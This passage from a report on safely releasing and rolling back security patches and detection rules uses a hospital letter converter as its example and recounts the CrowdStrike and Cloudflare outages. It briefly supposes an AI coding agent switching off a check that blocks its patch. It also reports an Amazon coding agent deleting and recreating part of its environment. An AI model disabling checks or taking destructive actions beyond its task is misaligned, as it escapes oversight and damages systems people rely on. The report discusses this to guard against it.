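If a blocking rule causes problems, the team switches it to alert-only mode, because turning it off would also hide real attacks. Before blocking begins, the team tests this change by launching a shell that the rule blocks, switching the rule to alert-only mode and launching the shell again. The second time, the shell should run and still raise an alert.

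### Stages for the converter patch

The hospital receives about 2,000 letters a day. It sets up a second machine with the new converter and gradually sends more letters there:

| Stage | Measurements | Stop if | Who can stop it | Tested way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test copy | Time per letter at twice the busiest hour's load; memory; open files | Conversion is over 20% slower than before | Code owner | Reinstall the old version and convert 1,000 letters |
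| 5% of letters, two days | Rejections, crashes, waiting time | The converter crashes or rejects a genuine letter | Operator on duty | Send the letters to the old machine |
| 50% of letters, three days | The same | The same | The same | The same |
| All letters | The same, including the busiest hour of the week | The same | The same | Keep the old machine ready for 30 days |

The operator may stop the release without asking anyone, but only the service owner may restart it. An unnecessary stop delays the release by a few hours, and an operator who has to find a manager first might wait too long.

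Cloudflare runs new software on its own employees' traffic first, then on that of a growing share of customers, starting with free users. The hospital can likewise move routine letters first and urgent cancer referrals last.

A partial release protects less than its percentage suggests. If half of the letters still go to the old converter, an attacker who uploads five malicious letters has a 97% chance of reaching it at least once (1 − 0.5⁵). If 5% go there, 60 uploads give a 95% chance. The firewall rule that rejects malformed letters therefore has to stay on until the old converter receives no letters. If attackers are already using the flaw, the hospital can shorten the stages to an hour each, which still leaves time to notice a crash.

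### How large a trial has to be

The patch also changed the program that prints patients' names on labels, which runs on 4,000 of the hospital's computers. If each computer has a chance p of showing a fault, the chance that the fault appears at least once in a trial of n computers is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault that affects one computer in 500, the chance of seeing it in a trial of 100 computers is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 18%.

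| Computers in the trial | Fault strikes 1 in 50 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 87% | 18% | 2% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 86% | 18% |
| 1,500 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

A clean trial on 100 computers is therefore weak evidence against a fault that would affect about eight of the 4,000. The trial is still worth running, because it will almost certainly catch a fault that affects most computers, and those faults do the most damage.

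The hospital also has to find out about the fault. If users report only half of the bad labels, the chance of hearing about the one-in-500 fault in a trial of 1,000 falls from 86% to 63%. The hospital can raise that chance by having the program report its own errors.

The formula assumes that the fault affects computers at random. If it affects only those that use one old model of label printer, a random trial of 100 computers may miss it, but even a small trial will find it if it includes at least one computer for each printer model. The team should therefore choose computers that differ in the ways most likely to matter.

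Releasing a change to more computers doesn't help find a fault that only a rare event triggers. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises Microsoft's initial report on an outage of its e-mail and meeting services on 13 November 2026. In July, Microsoft had released a fix for the servers that receive this traffic. The fix contained a bug that could lock up a server under a certain kind of load, but it caused no trouble for over three months. Then Teams traffic moved to servers it shared with e-mail while nearly 14% of their capacity was out of service, and American peak hours began. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. The outage lasted almost 24 hours, and the usual tools for reversing a change didn't help because the change was months old.

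### When undoing a patch reopens the flaw

Unlike undoing an ordinary update, undoing a security patch restores a vulnerability along with the version that worked. By then, anyone who has compared the patched and unpatched versions may know how to exploit it.

A week after the converter's full release, a group of family doctors installs new software that counts the end marker as part of a name's length, so each file appears one byte short. The converter rejects 60 genuine letters a day. The staged release couldn't have caught this, because no such letters existed at the time.

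Staff can handle each rejected letter by hand for 20. Using the earlier figures for the cost of an attack and for the firewall rule, the choices cost:

| Choice | Cost a day at a 0.2% daily chance of attack | At 1% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keep the patch and handle 60 letters by hand | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Undo the patch, firewall rule on | 3,400 | 5,000 |
| Undo the patch, firewall rule off | 4,000 | 20,000 |

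The hospital keeps the patch while its developers write a correction that accepts these letters and copies only the bytes present. At the lower risk, undoing the patch would be cheaper than keeping it only if the converter rejected more than 170 letters a day. Because the correction changes the same dangerous operation, the hospital tests it, has a person read it and releases it in stages again.

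If the converter had been crashing on every letter, the hospital would have had to undo the patch. The order of the steps matters:

1. Switch on the firewall rule and confirm that it stops the proof of concept. If it doesn't, switch off uploads.
2. Restore the old converter.
3. Reopen the vulnerability finding, because the hospital's records still list it as fixed.
4. Watch the shell rule's alerts closely and set a date for the replacement patch.

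The hospital should roll back only the part that failed. By now the new converter has stored some names of up to 128 bytes, and the old printing program can overflow on any name longer than 91 bytes. The new printing program therefore has to stay, even if the hospital restores the old converter. A rollback test should include data that the new version has written.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

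The CrowdStrike failure mentioned earlier began with a change to detection content. CrowdStrike describes this content as matching criteria developed by its detection engineers, and doesn't say that AI drafted it. The content is a file of settings for the sensor, the program CrowdStrike runs on each protected computer. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer.

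In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that abuse named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch because the test content accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to read it. The 12 automated test cases and a stress test in March passed, and four releases to customers in March and April also succeeded.

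On 19 July, CrowdStrike released content that required a particular value in the 21st input. An automatic validator checked this content against the definition, which allowed 21 inputs, and passed it. On customers' computers, the sensor had no 21st value to read, so it read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

The update reached every customer at once because CrowdStrike released its software in stages but not its detection content. New sensor software went to the company's own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection content bypassed these controls so that CrowdStrike could respond quickly to new threats. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released the July content based on the March test, its trust in the validator and the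 earlier successful releases.

CrowdStrike withdrew the content after 78 minutes, but this helped only computers that hadn't yet received it. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the sensors to come back online. A rollback method therefore has to work on a system that the change has already broken. The hospital can test this by breaking its copy of the converter's machine so badly that it won't start, then timing the repair.

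Afterwards CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. The company now tests every field with specific values and tests every new piece of content before release. It releases new content to a small group and then to wider ones, allowing time at each stage to gather measurements. Customers can choose when and where they receive it.

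Two of the causes could easily recur with AI drafts. The validator relied on the same wrong definition as the content, just as a model can misread something and repeat the mistake in the test for its patch. The earlier releases had never used the faulty part, so their success didn't show that the July release was safe. A team that has approved 50 good rules from a model still has to run the 51st in the real monitoring system. Since the fault could crash any Windows computer with a recent sensor, a short trial on a few of them would probably have revealed it.

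### Cloudflare's outage of December 2025

Cloudflare's outage began with an urgent response to a critical flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare wanted to filter out attacks exploiting the flaw before they reached its customers. Cloudflare (2025) doesn't say that AI drafted any of the changes.

To inspect larger requests, engineers raised the amount of each request the filter could hold from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. While releasing this change gradually, they noticed that an internal tool for testing new rules didn't support the larger size. They didn't need the tool at the time, so they switched it off through a separate system that sends settings to every server within seconds.

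The company followed the standard procedure and used a killswitch, a control for disabling a misbehaving rule. It had used the killswitch several times before, but never on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The software skipped the rule as intended, then failed when it looked for the skipped rule's result, which didn't exist. The error had been in the code for years.

| Time (UTC) | Event on 5 December |
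|---|---|
| 08:47 | The setting starts to spread |
| 08:48 | It has reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automatic alerts; engineers declare an incident |
| 09:11 | Engineers reverse the setting |
| 09:12 | Service returns to normal |

The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. Alerts came within three minutes, but reversing the change took another 21. Cloudflare later said that its own security controls had kept staff from the tools they needed in this outage and in a longer one on 18 November. The November outage also started with a setting that spread everywhere at once. Cloudflare had begun to change how it released settings, but it hadn't finished by December.

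The small change made to support the protection against the React flaw skipped the staged release that the protection itself went through. An AI coding agent could cause the same problem by switching off a check that interferes with its patch. Reviewers should therefore list every change that a repair needs, including changes to settings and test tools, and put them all through the stages. The outage also shows that a method for undoing a change may work for one kind of rule and fail for another, so the hospital should test it on the rule it is about to release.

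By May 2026, Cloudflare was releasing most of its internal settings gradually, with automatic reversal. A server that can't read a new setting keeps the last one that worked, where possible. The company also created emergency access routes for 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using them. But safety improvements are also changes to production, and Cloudflare (2026) reports that another outage, on 20 February, began with a change meant to replace a risky manual process with a safer automatic one.

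### Have AI drafts caused harm in production?

A short search found no documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which an AI-drafted security patch caused harm in production. The search did not specifically cover detection rules. Several cases come close, but each lacks an important element.

The most serious cases are the American outages of November 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked botched patches to failures at several banks and in an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. AI models had helped to find the flaws, but Forlini doesn't say who or what wrote the patches. Another outlet's phrase "AI-driven patches" could describe patches written by AI or by people. The link between the patches and the outages rests on statements to Congress and the press, not on a published technical investigation,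 but it is plausible. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers may exploit the flaws first. If incomplete testing caused the outages, a hospital could suffer the same failure with patches written entirely by people.

Amazon's outages involve AI more directly, though they don't involve security patches. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) repeats a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour outage of Amazon's cloud service in December by deleting and recreating part of its environment. Amazon blamed people for the problems. After a further series of outages, IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code* (2026) reports, a company spokesperson said that only one was related to AI and that none involved AI-generated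 code. An internal briefing note had listed the use of generative AI among the contributing factors. Both statements can be true, because a person can cause an outage by following a model's bad advice.

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code, but that figure is for code in general and gives no rate for security patches. Woodruff believes that developers can no longer review AI-written code properly, but he says the best objection to his argument is that nobody can point to one outage caused by such code. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with its November outage.

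*Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) discusses a Linux kernel change that a language model wrote completely, including its description. Sasha Levin, an experienced kernel developer, reviewed and tested the change, and the responsible maintainer accepted it for version 6.15, which was released with it. Readers of the article then noticed that the change had dropped a performance hint without explanation, a small fault that both Levin and the maintainer had missed. The maintainer said he would have looked more closely had he known that a model wrote the code. The change wasn't a security patch, and nobody reported any harm.

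This case also shows why a lack of documented failures is weak evidence of safety, since investigators may never learn that a model drafted an unlabeled change. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) describes a later discussion in which kernel developers argued for labeling model-drafted patches, partly so that they could find every patch from one tool and look for patterns in its bugs. The hospital can already do this because its review records include the model version.

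### Review after release

A rule can stop working long after its release, even if nobody changes it. The hospital therefore sets a review date one year ahead for each rule and three months ahead for each exclusion. On that date, the rule's owner receives a review task, or the security lead does if the owner has left. Rules and exclusions stay active past the date because automatic expiry would leave a gap that nobody had chosen.

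The owner checks whether the monitored system still exists, whether a staged attack still raises an alert and whether each exclusion is still necessary. A rule may go a year without alerts because there were no attacks, so that alone isn't a reason to delete it. Temporary mitigations need a date too. If the firewall rule for malformed letters stays on after every machine has the patch, the hospital will keep losing 3,000 letters a day for almost no protection.

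The rule needs an immediate re-test after some events, including a new log format, a new converter version or an operating-system upgrade that changes which shell runs. The team may not hear about all of these events, so it also needs a regular signal that the rule works. The nightly maintenance job used to provide one by starting shells from the converter. If the developers improve that job so that it no longer starts a shell, the signal will disappear.

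The hospital replaces it with a harmless test shell that runs once a day and should raise a marked alert. If the alert doesn't arrive, software notifies the detection engineer. A rule that breaks at a random time goes unnoticed for about 15 days on average with only the monthly staged attack, and for half a day with the daily test.

The team should also turn each failure in production into a test. The letter whose stated length was one byte too long goes into the converter's regression tests, and an attack that a rule missed goes into the set of staged attacks. The faulty draft can serve as a planted error for reviewers to find. As with the earlier tests, the team keeps some of these cases hidden from the model.

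Cloudflare turns lessons from incidents into written rules for all its engineers. AI reviewers compare each code change with these rules and require an additional manual review if they find a possible violation. The company says the rules would have stopped the faulty code behind both the November and December outages. Since it wrote them with those outages in mind, a better test is whether they catch a fault nobody has seen before.
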